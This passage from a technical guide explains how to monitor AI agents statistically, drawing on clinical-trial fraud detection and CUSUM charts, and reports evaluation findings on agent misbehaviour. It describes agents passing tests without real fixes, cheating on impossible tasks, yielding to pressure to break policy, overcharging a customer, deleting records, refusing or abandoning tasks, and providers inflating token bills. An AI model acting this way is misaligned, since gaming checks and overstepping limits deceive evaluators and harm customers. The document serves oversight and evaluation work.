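A source can have a normal success rate and still be dangerous. Suppose all 20 agents in the example fail 60% of their 200 runs, so each has 120 failures. Most of these are wrong answers, but occasionally an agent deletes a customer's records. Nineteen of the agents have 19 deletions between them in 2,280 failures, while the remaining agent has 8 in its 120.

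At the other agents' rate, 120 failures would include one deletion on average, and eight or more would occur by chance in about one in 100,000 samples. That calculation treats the rate as known, but the rate is estimated from only 19 deletions. Fisher's exact test accounts for this uncertainty and gives a probability of about 1 in 30,000. If the tester checks ten kinds of failure for each of the 20 agents, the Bonferroni correction multiplies this probability by 200, to about 0.6%, which is still strong evidence.

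The success rates don't show this because the seven extra deletions replaced some of the ordinary failures. If they had been added to the ordinary failures instead, the agent's failure rate would have been 63.5%, only one standard error above the baseline.

An excess of deletions is easy to detect because deletions are normally rare, just as faults are easy to detect in software that rarely fails. If one deletion is expected, six are enough to put an agent above the upper 99.8% limit. An agent that deletes records in one of every 15 failures would reach six about 82% of the time.

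But the tester has to know to count deletions. Often nobody knows in advance how a bad source will differ from the others, so the tester has to compare the sources in many ways at once.

### Central statistical monitoring

People who run clinical trials do this with central statistical monitoring, the comparison of data across hospitals (called centres) described earlier. It can reveal careless or invented data, because someone who invents patients can easily get the average blood pressure right but will find it much harder to imitate everything else about real data.

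Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, reviewed 24 papers on these methods from 2012 to 2022. The main comparisons are:

- **Means and shapes.** Analysts compare each variable's average and how lopsided or heavy-tailed its distribution is.
- **Variances.** Invented measurements often vary too little, especially when the same patient has several.
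- **Correlations.** If heavier patients have higher blood pressure everywhere except at one centre, someone may have filled in the two columns separately.
- **Digits.** People who make up numbers tend to favour some final digits over others.
- **Missing data.** A centre may leave fields blank or report fewer events than its number of patients would suggest.

Some digit tests use Benford's law, which predicts how often each leading digit appears in many kinds of data. Honest data can also depart from this law. For example, most systolic blood pressures start with a 1, whoever measures them. Fronc and colleagues' claim that data inconsistent with the law imply fraud is therefore too strong. Comparing one centre's digits with those of the other centres avoids this problem.

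A simpler version of the approach monitors a few chosen quantities. Valdés-Márquez, Hopewell and colleagues (2011), in *A key risk indicator approach to central statistical monitoring*, developed one for a trial with over 25,000 participants. They flagged centres that reported serious side effects at less than half the median rate, a cut-off they call arbitrary. They also flagged very short visits, measured by how long staff kept the electronic form open. For blood results, they used a regression to remove differences that patients' characteristics could explain, then compared centres by the mean, variance and shape of what was left.

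### A stroke trial with known fraud

Fraud by a trial centre rarely becomes public, so researchers have few real cases on which to test these methods. One comes from the Second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2), which tested aspirin and dipyridamole from 1989 to 1995. It enrolled 7,040 patients at 60 centres, including 438 at the centre numbered 2013. Most of those 438 were real stroke patients, but they never received the treatments.

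De Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021) used the case as a blind test in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*. The analyst received the trial's database without being told which centre had committed the fraud, or how. Software ran 838 statistical tests on each centre, comparing it with all the others. Of these, 337 concerned missing data and how much each centre had reported. Mixed-effects models allowed for ordinary differences between centres, much as the added variance t² does in a funnel plot.

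The software combined each centre's p-values into one score. In the simplified form that Fronc and colleagues give, the combined value is

exp( Σ wⱼ log pⱼ / Σ wⱼ )

where pⱼ is the p-value of test j and wⱼ is its weight. This is a weighted geometric mean, with lower weights for tests that largely repeat one another. A resampling procedure then determines how often a centre would get such a low value by chance. The final score rises as that probability falls, so a score of 1.3 corresponds to a probability of 5% and a score of 4 to one in 10,000.

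Five centres scored above 1.3, and the fraudulent one ranked second, with 4.14. It had reported serious side effects but no minor ones. Its patients' pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results varied too little, and they followed their treatment suspiciously closely. The trial's investigators later found that the centre's blood samples were mixtures of blood from a few people.

The highest score, 5.0, belonged to an honest centre whose 113 patients were older and sicker than those elsewhere. An agent can likewise look unusual if it receives unusual tasks. The other three flagged centres scored between 1.46 and 1.55. With 60 centres and a 5% threshold, about three healthy centres should be flagged by chance, so these three may have been healthy.

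De Viron and colleagues also repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the database to see how soon the software would have flagged centre 2013.

| Share of the centre's data | Date | Score | Probability by chance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | November 1990 | 1.15 | 0.07 | 6 |
| 25% | May 1991 | 1.73 | 0.018 | 4 |
| 30% | September 1991 | 1.83 | 0.015 | 3 |
| 50% | February 1992 | 2.88 | 0.001 | 2 |
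| 75% | December 1992 | 4.27 | 0.00005 | 2 |
| 100% | June 1995 | 4.14 | 0.00007 | 2 |

de Viron and colleagues conclude that a quarter of the data would have been enough. The trial's staff ordered a detailed statistical assessment of the centre in June 1992, so the software would have been 13 months ahead of them. But this depends on the 5% threshold. A Bonferroni correction for 60 centres requires a probability below 0.0008, which the centre reached only some time between February and December 1992. With that threshold, the software might not have beaten the staff at all. A sponsor willing to look into three or four centres at a time would still have gained a year.

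The analysis also used cleaned data from a finished trial, which probably made the fraud easier to find. Several of the researchers worked at CluePoints, a company that makes such software. The fraud would have been hard to see in the trial's overall result, which barely changed when the trial's leaders excluded the centre.

### How well researchers have tested the methods

Fronc and colleagues list 13 studies that applied established methods to data. Only seven used data with known problems. In four of these, researchers had altered real trial data, for instance by adding errors. The other three used unaltered data with known fraud, and two of them used ESPS2. One of the ESPS2 studies found centre 2013 with a simpler procedure that used only the data collected when patients joined the trial.

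The methods' success on ESPS2 is therefore encouraging, but it is largely evidence about one dishonest centre that enrolled far more patients than most. It doesn't show how often the methods would miss a smaller or more careful fraud. When a method flags something in the six studies without known problems, somebody has to find out whether the flag was right.

### What to compare in agents' runs

The trial methods carry over to agents quite directly. The causes in the last column are possibilities to check.

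| In a trial | In agents' runs | Possible cause if one agent differs |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of side effect reported | Share of failures in each category | A harmful habit, a faulty tool |
| Missing values | Missing steps, ungraded runs | Broken logging |
| Length of visits | Run length, tokens, cost | Loops, a changed step limit, a different model |
| Spread of repeated measurements | Spread of run lengths | Stored answers instead of work |
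| Patients who drop out | Refusals, runs abandoned early | Safety training, a provider's filter |
| Suspiciously good compliance | Implausibly high success | Leaked answers, a lenient grader |

The agent's behaviour affects run length and cost, which makes them unsafe to adjust for but good signs of a fault. They also depend on the task, so the tester has to allow for task mix here too.

Comparing averages can miss an agent whose runs vary by an unusual amount. Suppose the agents' runs last 40 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and one agent also averages 40 steps but has a standard deviation of 16. If run lengths follow a bell curve, the standard error of a standard deviation is about s/√(2n), where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of runs. For 200 runs and a standard deviation of 20, this is 1 step, so the agent's standard deviation is 4 standard errors below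 the overall value. Real run lengths are usually skewed, which makes the standard error larger, so resampling the runs gives a safer estimate.

An unusual combination can also reveal a fault when neither measure is unusual alone. The Mahalanobis distance captures this by allowing for how variables move together. For two variables it is the square root of

( z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂² ) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the source's distances from the average in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the variables. Suppose that agents with longer runs usually cost more, with a correlation of 0.9. An agent whose runs are 1.5 standard deviations longer and 1.5 more expensive than average has a distance of 1.5. If its runs are that much longer but that much *cheaper*, the distance is 6.7. Its vendor may have switched it to a cheaper model.

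Rare failures cause a problem for the many regression models that use the logarithm of the odds, which is infinite when the count is zero. If agents average one deletion each, about seven of the 19 healthy ones will have none. Fneish, Ellenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Application of Statistical Methods for Central Statistical Monitoring*, face the same problem with side effects at centres in a German multiple sclerosis registry. They propose either a Bayesian model that treats extreme differences as implausible or a correction that in effect adds small made-up observations. With few categories, exact tests like the one at the start of this section are simpler.

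A combined score works well for finding a source that is slightly unusual in many ways, but it can obscure a single very serious difference. For a healthy source, the negative natural logarithm of a p-value averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a tester runs 838 independent tests on an agent, and one of them, like the test for deletions, has a p-value of 1 in 100,000. That raises the average by only 0.36 standard errors. If 48 of the tests had p-values of 0.01 instead, the average would rise by about 6 standard errors. Averaging over tests dilutes a single dangerous failure just as averaging over agents does, so the tester should keep a separate count of each kind of failure that would do serious harm.

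### What HAL's log study searched for

A person or a program must read the logs to count failures by category. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes a large attempt at this. The researchers used Docent, a tool in which a language model checks each log against written criteria. They used GPT-5 as the language model and analysed 2,184 logs from 48 combinations of model and scaffold on four benchmarks.

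They looked for three kinds of problem: violated instructions, failed tool calls, and obstacles in the environment, such as a crashed browser. They also looked for successful recoveries from mistakes, attempts to verify an answer, and shortcuts. The table shows how often the judge found each kind of problem in failed and successful runs. It leaves out the airline benchmark because leaked test tasks had spoiled the results.

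| Problem, as a share of failed / successful runs | AssistantBench (web research) | SciCode (scientific programming) | CORE-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated instruction | 67% / 45% | 11% / 0% | 63% / 28% |
| Failed tool call | 32% / 25% | 98% / 100% | 90% / 84% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 56% / 2% | 44% / 28% | 40% / 11% |

Nearly every SciCode run had at least one failed tool call, so whether an agent had one barely helps distinguish agents there. The number of failed calls per run would be more useful. The gap between 56% and 2% on AssistantBench is partly due to the criterion used there, which counted only runs that ended without a final answer, and those runs were very unlikely to succeed.

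To check the judge, people reviewed samples of flagged runs for three of the criteria. They agreed with 87% of 49 flags for violated instructions on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 for the same problem on the airline tasks, and all 31 for verification on CORE-Bench. They didn't estimate how many cases the judge had missed, because that would have meant reading many long unflagged logs. The published precision figures pool all agents, so they don't show whether the judge was equally precise for each one.

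According to the paper, agents with the same accuracy can carry very different risks. In one airline run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 had a budget of $1,000 but charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. The paper gives only individual examples, which show that dangerous failures happen but not which agents are most prone to them.

Kirgis and colleagues make the missing comparison using 13 airline tasks in which a simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy. A judge counted how often the agent gave in, including only cases where the policy clearly forbade the request and the agent broke the policy after the customer's pressure. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on the benchmark's strict measure, the share of tasks that an agent passes five times out of five, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The factor of four is rough because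 there were only 13 tasks, but a company choosing between the two would want to know about the difference.

### Refusals and resignations in AISI's transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports similar differences between agents. It covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents based on nine models, or ten attempts per exercise for each model. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up easily on difficult tasks, declaring them in effect impossible in about 30% of their messages. The institute had told the agents to call a tool on every turn, but two did so less than half the time.

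A success rate makes all of these look like a lack of skill, but they have different causes. Refusals probably come from the model's training, while the filter is the provider's and could disappear if the same model ran elsewhere.

Counting refusals is also far more sensitive than watching the failure rate. Suppose a healthy agent refuses 1% of its tasks and fails 60% overall. If an update makes it refuse 10%, its failure rate rises to about 63.6%. Over 200 runs, that increase is only about one standard error, while the expected number of refusals rises from 2 to 20.

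AISI doesn't name the models in its post or say how accurately it classified their messages. But some of its measures hardly need a judge. For example, a short program can count tool calls and apply the same rule to every agent.

### Successes of the wrong kind

An agent can also succeed in ways the evaluator didn't intend, for example by finding a published solution. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old evaluation logs for this and had people confirm each successful case. Five models had attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once each. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the software, and no other model passed any that way. o3 was the only model to pass tasks by looking up newer code, which it did twice.

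The evidence against o4-mini is much stronger than the evidence against o3. If the five models were equally prone to such changes, all five of o4-mini's cases would fall on a single model about once in 625 samples. Two cases would fall on the same model one time in five, so the results for o3 could easily be chance. Even o4-mini's five cases add only 1 point to its success rate, which has a standard error of about 2 points.

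On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, CAISI found three such successes by GPT-5 and one by o3. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases. The number of attempts differed between models, so these counts aren't directly comparable. Failed attempts at cheating were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models charted for Cybench tried to guess an answer on at least one task, and none succeeded. A tester who looks only at passing runs would miss these attempts, which show how an agent behaves when it gets stuck.

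Sometimes the task is at fault. On CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, several models from two companies bypassed the intended problem on the same few tasks. Splitting these cases by task as well as by model pointed to a few loopholes, whereas splitting them by model alone would have suggested that several models were at fault.

Later reports include much higher rates. Superconductor's *Preventing agent cheating* reports evidence of cheating in 20 of 30 pieces of work by xAI's 2026 model Grok 4.5, and says cheating was uncommon among the agents tested earlier. If the results are independent, which they may not be, the 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 83%. This is one company's small test, and the difference is hard to judge without counts for the earlier agents.

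The source can also be whoever submitted the agent. In Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, the maintainers removed OB-1 and Pilot because of how their makers had prepared them, though Pilot's makers called this an accident. The maintainers also changed some of ForgeCode's passing runs to failures. The update doesn't give the share of runs affected for any entry, so readers can't use it to compare entries.

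Tasks that nobody can solve honestly are a sharper test, because any success on them is suspicious. NIST describes work by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers who built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Broken tasks in an ordinary benchmark can provide some of the same benefit. If other agents pass five such tasks only 2% of the time, an agent with the same pass rate has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of passing three or more. Three passes would add only 1.5 percentage points to an agent's success rate over 200 runs.

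### The argument over log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can credibly evaluate agents without analysing logs. People use a score to judge what an agent can do, how useful it will be in practice and whether it is safe to deploy. But the score alone doesn't show whether the agent found a leaked answer, depended on conditions that won't exist in real use, or did something dangerous on the way to a correct result.

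Their main example is the set of airline tasks, half of which they found to be flawed. Without the flawed tasks, the share of tasks that an agent passed five times out of five, averaged over 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the flawed ones. Some rise was inevitable, because the search for flawed tasks began with those that almost no agent passed. But people then reviewed each task, and an agent can't reasonably be blamed for failing one whose answer key contradicts the airline's policy.

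Kirgis and colleagues say that log analysis is still needed because benchmark designers can't foresee everything an agent will try, especially on long tasks, though they accept that better benchmarks could in theory make it unnecessary. Problems in Terminal-Bench 2 support their view. According to *Every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, each task had received about three hours of human review, and the designers had also set an agent to look for ways to cheat. Claude Opus 4.5 still rated 15 tasks low on how well their tests covered the work, and the post's author judged that tasks with such ratings had real problems.

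That audit, however, covered the tasks and their tests, not the agents' logs. It shows that even careful benchmarks have flaws and that evaluators can find some of them without logs. The two methods work best together, since designers can repair the loopholes that turn up in logs. Even a perfect benchmark would not show someone looking for a faulty vendor or server why a failure occurred.

Others object that results are what matter, so an unexpected shortcut is a sign of skill. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, where the shortcut may not work. This reply is convincing for tests but weaker for live work, where the customer may only want a correct result, however the agent reached it, as long as the method did no damage.

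The most serious objection is that automated judges make mistakes too, and checking each judge with another could go on forever. Kirgis and colleagues measured some of these mistakes when they looked for flawed airline tasks. The table compares two models and a team at Amazon with the researchers' manual review of the 50 tasks.

| Reviewer | Tasks called flawed | Share of those that the manual review confirmed | Share of the 25 flawed tasks found |
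|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The models missed very little but raised many false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the manual review on 80% of all 50 tasks, compared with 82% for the Amazon team, so part of the disagreement comes from tasks that people also disagree on. The comparison may make the models look better than they are, because the manual reviewers started from an automated list. Several of the paper's authors also work at organisations that build log-analysis tools, including the one that develops Docent.

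Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a log for one specific behaviour is much easier than doing the task, so a model that performs poorly as an agent can still be a competent judge. They also expect that an evaluator will usually learn more from reading existing logs closely than from doing extra runs. This is plausible when the evaluator doesn't yet know why agents fail, but closer reading won't help a tester who already knows what to count and has too few runs.

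Estimating how common an ordinary failure is for each agent requires the corrections for judge error described earlier. Judge error is easier to handle when the tester is looking for rare and serious failures, because people can check every flag. CAISI warns that random spot checks aren't enough for these failures, because they may miss infrequent behaviour altogether.

In the example, the 20 agents have 27 deletions in 4,000 runs. If the judge flags all 27 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other runs, it will produce about 47 flags. A person can read those 47 logs in a few days and remove the false flags. The judge should therefore flag anything doubtful, because a false flag takes only a few minutes to check, while a missed deletion makes the worst agent look more like the others.

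## Watching each source over time

The checks so far apply to one finished batch of runs. In daily use, new runs keep arriving and an update can break an agent that used to work, so the operator has to keep checking. But repeating the same test every day eventually flags every source, including those with nothing wrong.

Suppose the operator compares each day's new runs with the 99.8% limits. A sound agent has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm on any one day and a 52% chance of at least one over a year. With 20 such agents, a false alarm will occur about every 25 days.

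False alarms also build up if you test the running total instead of each day's runs, but more slowly, because successive totals share most of their data. Ten equally spaced tests of the total at the 5% level give a false alarm about 19% of the time. Klim McPherson described the problem to doctors in 1974 and gave a table of stricter thresholds to correct for it, as *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004) note in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* that a false alarm is certain if the series never ends.

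The running total is also slow to show a recent change, because old results dilute the new ones. Suppose an agent fails 60% of its first 2,000 runs, and then a fault raises its failure rate to 75%. After 100 faulty runs, its overall failure rate is only 60.7%. It will typically take about 500 faulty runs for the overall rate to cross the upper 99.8% limit.

### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids the dilution by forgetting good news. The operator chooses a baseline failure rate p₀ and a worse rate p₁ that would matter. Each run then gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much more probable its result is at p₁ than at p₀:

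failure: log( p₁ / p₀ )  success: log( (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) )

For a rise from 60% to 75%, a failure scores log(0.75/0.60) = +0.22 and a success scores log(0.25/0.40) = −0.47. The chart adds up the scores but never drops below zero:

Xₜ = max( 0, Xₜ₋₁ + mₜ )

where mₜ is the score of run t and X₀ is 0. Seven runs might go like this.

| Run | Result | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | +0.22 | 0.22 |
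| 2 | Failure | +0.22 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Success | −0.47 | 0 (instead of −0.02) |
| 4 | Failure | +0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5 | Failure | +0.22 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Failure | +0.22 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Success | −0.47 | 0.20 |

A healthy agent's total falls by 0.054 per run on average, so it keeps returning to the floor at zero. The faulty agent's total rises by 0.050 per run on average. If the alarm is set at 5, the faulty agent takes roughly 5/0.05 = 100 runs to trigger it. The exact average is about 86, because the floor cancels some of the early decreases. Without the floor, a long period of good results would push the total far below zero, and a later fault would take longer to raise it to the alarm level.

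With the same alarm level, the chart takes roughly 36 runs to catch a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 20%. Each failure scores +1.39 and each success −0.17, because a failure is strong evidence of a rise when failures are rare. The chart also catches rises it wasn't designed for, though more slowly. If the success rate of the agent in the example fell by only 10 points, to 70%, the alarm would take about 170 runs.

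Tasks of different difficulty are easy to include. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the version for patients with different risks. If p is the expected failure rate for this particular task and the fault multiplies the odds of failure by R, the scores are

failure: log( R / (1 − p + Rp) )  success: log( 1 / (1 − p + Rp) )

A rise from 60% to 75% doubles the odds, so R is 2. A failure adds 0.13 on a hard task that healthy agents fail 75% of the time, and 0.51 on an easy task that they fail 20% of the time. An agent that suddenly starts failing easy tasks therefore sets off the alarm sooner.

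The expected rates should come from before the monitoring starts. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, compared newborns' health scores in 2005 against a baseline from births in 2001 to 2004. They ran one total to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a poor score and another to detect a halving of those odds. A total that detects improvement is useful for agents too, because a sudden improvement can mean leaked answers or a broken grader.

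### Choosing the alarm level

A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. The averages for the chart above are roughly these.

| Alarm level | Runs to detect a rise to 75% | Runs between false alarms, one agent | Runs per agent between false alarms, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 | 400 | 20 |
| 5 | 86 | 3,500 | 180 |
| 8 | 146 | 73,000 | 3,700 |

A higher alarm level is worth the added delay. Raising the level by 1 adds about 20 runs to the delay but makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer. To keep the overall false alarm rate for m sources the same as for one, the operator adds log m to the level, which is about 3 for 20 agents. If each agent does 50 runs a day, raising the level from 5 to 8 delays detection by just over a day and lengthens the gap between false alarms from under four days to over ten weeks.

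These figures assume independent runs and a correct baseline. A stable agent that has always failed 64% of its runs would set off an alarm set at 5 about every 750 runs instead of every 3,500. It therefore makes sense to give each source its own baseline if there's a trusted period to take it from. An operator who does this still needs to compare sources with each other, or an agent that was bad from the start will count as normal.

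Poloniecki and colleagues show the same trade-off in real data. St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in September 2000 because staff feared that more patients were dying than before. Since 1986, 79 of its 371 transplant patients (21%) had died within 30 days, against a benchmark of 15%. The table shows when each of six tests would first have raised an alarm, and how likely each was to raise a false alarm at some point in the series.

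| Test | First alarm, at operation | Chance of a false alarm over 371 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Average above 15% | 16 | 17% |
| Average above 20% | 19 | 28% |
| Sequential probability ratio test | 56 | 5% |
| CUSUM | 57 | 11% |
| Five deaths in a row | 230 | 2.3% |
| Eight deaths in ten operations | 230 | 0.2% |

The tests that reacted first are also the most prone to false alarms. A seventh method signalled an improvement at operation 104. Someone who picks from this many tests after seeing the results can get nearly any answer, and Poloniecki and colleagues point out that nobody can then calculate the chosen test's false alarm rate.

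The CUSUM's reported average delay of 29 operations, for a rise in the death rate from 15% to 20%, looks wrong. At the higher rate, 29 operations produce only about 1.5 extra deaths, and the chart needs an excess of more than nine to signal.

### Bristol and Shipman

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, asked when this kind of monitoring would have sounded an alarm in two British medical scandals, one over heart surgery on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary and the other over Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients.

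Their method is closely related to the CUSUM. It adds up the same kind of scores, but instead of a floor it has two boundaries, an upper one for raising an alarm and a lower one for concluding that performance is acceptable. They applied it to deaths within 30 days of surgery for Bristol patients under a year old, from 1984 to 1995, and to yearly deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, from 1979 to 1997. For comparison, they included a London team that performed heart surgery on adults.

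With reasonable boundaries, the test could have raised an alarm about Bristol once the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register came out. It would have raised one about Shipman in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. The London surgeons showed no significant deviation.

The 12-year gap for Shipman matters more than any detail of the method, because one reasonable choice of comparison would have flagged him 13 years before his arrest in 1998 and another would hardly have helped. An alarm at the end of 1985 would have come after about 64 of the roughly 260 killings that the public inquiry considered confirmed or probable. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) explains that even this was possible only in theory, because nobody had data on individual family doctors' death rates at the time.

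Shipman was already known to be a murderer, so a fairer test of the chart is how many innocent doctors it would have flagged with him. The inquiry commissioned a trial of CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999. *Following Shipman* reports that 33 doctors, including Shipman, crossed an alarm threshold designed to detect a moderate rise in deaths. That threshold had an estimated detection rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 5%, after allowing for the number of doctors. Spiegelhalter and Best show that a stricter version flagged 12 doctors, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explains their high death rates.

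England and Wales had at least 27,000 family doctors, so at the same rate even the stricter chart would have flagged about 320 of them. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such charts for screening, followed by a cautious investigation. Having many patients in care homes can trigger an alarm for a doctor, just as a hard mix of tasks can in agent evaluations, so an operator of agents should expect many alarms to have similarly innocent causes.

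English hospitals have had a system of this kind since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes monthly CUSUM alerts covering 122 diagnoses and procedures at every general acute hospital trust. The system grew out of analyses for the Bristol inquiry. Its early alerts were critical in starting the investigation of Stafford Hospital. The hospital's trust would have fallen inside the limits of one of the corrected funnel plots described earlier.

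### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm on a source with nothing wrong. If a false accusation would do serious harm, such as a claim that a company overcharged, an auditor may want a test whose total chance of a false alarm stays below 5% even if the audit never ends.

Such tests measure evidence as a gambler's winnings. A gambler who starts with $1, can't go into debt and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would have more than $1 on average, which fair games can't produce. The auditor sets up a bet that is fair if the provider is honest and favors the auditor if it isn't. Turning $1 into $20 is then good evidence of dishonesty, however many times the auditor checked along the way.

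*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) applies this to billing. Most providers charge per token, and the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A provider could report " Morocco" as three tokens when the model had produced it as one, and the customer couldn't tell.

For each answer, the auditor compares the reported number of tokens with an estimate of how many the model uses on average to write exactly that text. To get the estimate, the auditor makes a copy of the model write the text again several times, blocking any token that would lead to different words. This distorts the model's usual choices, so the calculation reweights the samples to correct for it. The difference between the reported and estimated lengths is the evidence, Eᵢ. It averages zero for an honest provider, because the estimate is unbiased. The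 test process starts at M₀ = 1 and is updated by

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λEᵢ)

where λ is the size of the bet. The auditor stops and flags the provider as soon as M exceeds 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit on false alarms.

The guarantee requires that 1 + λEᵢ never be negative, just as the gambler can't go into debt. Artola Velasco and colleagues took 400 results from an honest provider, found the largest λ that met this condition in all of them, and used 90% of it. For a small Llama model, λ was 0.07. If a provider adds two tokens to each answer, M grows by about 14% per answer and passes 20 after 23 answers. With one extra token per answer, M takes 45 answers to pass 20. These figures ignore random variation in E, which makes most real delays longer.

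In experiments, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers, and sooner when the overcharging was worse. It flagged no honest provider in 150 audits for each of three models, although a 5% false-alarm rate would have allowed seven or eight per model. But each audit stopped after 100 answers, and the providers were simulated, with two ways of cheating. The auditor also needs access to the model's probabilities, which for closed models would require the provider's cooperation or a legal duty to share them. The test works on saved bills, so a provider can't avoid detection by becoming honest once an audit begins.

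An operator can run the same kind of test on failures. The operator starts a running value at 1, multiplies it by 1.25 after each failure and by 0.625 after each success, and stops when it reaches 20. The logarithms of these multipliers are the CUSUM scores. An agent that fails 75% of its runs from the start would typically reach 20 after about 60 runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 20 agents at 5%, the operator would raise the threshold to 400, which the same agent would typically reach after about 120 runs.

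The guarantee makes the test slow to detect a fault that starts late. After 1,000 sound runs, the gambler's winnings have shrunk to almost nothing, and it would take about 1,150 more runs from the faulty agent to bring them up to 20. A CUSUM would need about 86 runs, because its floor in effect gives the gambler a new dollar whenever the old one is lost. An always-valid test therefore suits an audit or a new release, where any fault is present from the start. For routine monitoring, where a fault can start on any day, the CUSUM is usually the better choice.

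### When every source changes at once

Suppose customers start sending harder jobs, and each of the 20 agents now fails 70% of them. With a fixed baseline of 60%, every chart climbs, and most will sound an alarm within a few hundred runs, even though no agent is at fault. A new model version shared by all the agents or a stricter grader could have the same effect.

Comparing each agent with the other 19 over the same period removes the shared change, but it also hides any fault that all the agents share. A reference set helps distinguish such a fault from other shared changes. It is a fixed collection of tasks, with a fixed grader and environment, that every agent repeats at regular intervals.

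| Live jobs | Reference set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All agents worse | No change | Harder jobs |
| All agents worse | All agents worse | A shared model, scaffold or server fault |
| One agent worse | Same agent worse | A fault in that agent or its host |
| One agent worse | No change | Different jobs, or a fault that the set doesn't trigger |

Anthropic's misrouting of 2025, which took weeks to trace, could have looked like the last row.

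A change that affects all agents is easiest to detect in the pooled rate, as in a small trial release. If 20 agents each attempt 200 reference tasks in two successive rounds, and every agent's rate rises by 5 percentage points, the rise is more than four standard errors for the pooled rate but only one for any single agent's rate.

The reference set can change too, for example when a website it uses is redesigned or its tasks leak into training data. Rerunning an old, unaltered agent is a useful check. If the agent's results differ from before, the set or the grader has probably changed. This works only while the vendor still offers the old model version.

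After a planned upgrade, the operator has to decide whether to set a new baseline. Keeping the old one may cause constant alarms, but replacing it every time can hide a slow decline in performance. If each of six releases adds 2 points to the failure rate and the operator resets the baseline after each, the rate can rise from 60% to 72% without an alarm. It's safer to also keep a second chart with the original baseline.

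### What gets in the way in practice

All this assumes that the operator can see each source's runs and knows when something changed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) suggests that operators often lack this information. The report, which NIST published in March 2026, draws on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. It collects practitioners' complaints but doesn't measure how common each problem is.

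Several of the complaints apply to per-source charts. Participants had trouble keeping up with rapid vendor releases, each of which may require a new baseline. They couldn't see what outside companies' applications did with their data, so an operator may not learn that a source has changed. The report also lists drift detection and logging across distributed infrastructure among the unsolved problems.

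Participants also said that there were no trusted standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure. One said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results, which an alarm level is supposed to take into account. Teams calculate their metrics differently, which makes it hard to build one monitoring tool for all of them. The best interval between checks is still an open question. It matters less with a CUSUM, which can update after every run, but someone still has to decide how often to rerun the reference set.

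Rao and colleagues cite a warning that human reviewers may not keep up with live monitoring at scale, which is a reason to base the alarm level on how many alarms staff can investigate. If they can handle one false alarm a month from 20 agents that each do 50 runs a day, the level should be a little over 7. Workshop participants also said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. The operator should settle that before switching the charts on, including who receives an alarm and whether the source keeps getting jobs in the meantime.

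## Investigating a flagged source and reporting the results

A flag shows that a source's results are unusual but not why. The agent that failed 150 of its 200 runs might have a faulty grader, harder tasks, a wrong setting or a weak model, and each needs a different remedy. A sensible order for checking the possible causes is:

1. errors in the data and grading
2. task mix
3. infrastructure and configuration
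4. the conduct of the agent or its vendor

The order of the checks matters because a problem covered by an early check can look like one covered by a later check. If the grader rejects correct answers, the agent seems weak, and testing it on different servers won't reveal the grader's mistake. The early checks also take less work, since a person can regrade 30 runs in a day or two, while testing one component takes hundreds of new runs. Misconduct comes last because a false accusation does the most harm.

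The exception is a source that may be doing serious damage. If an agent seems to be deleting customers' records, the operator should stop sending it jobs before investigating.

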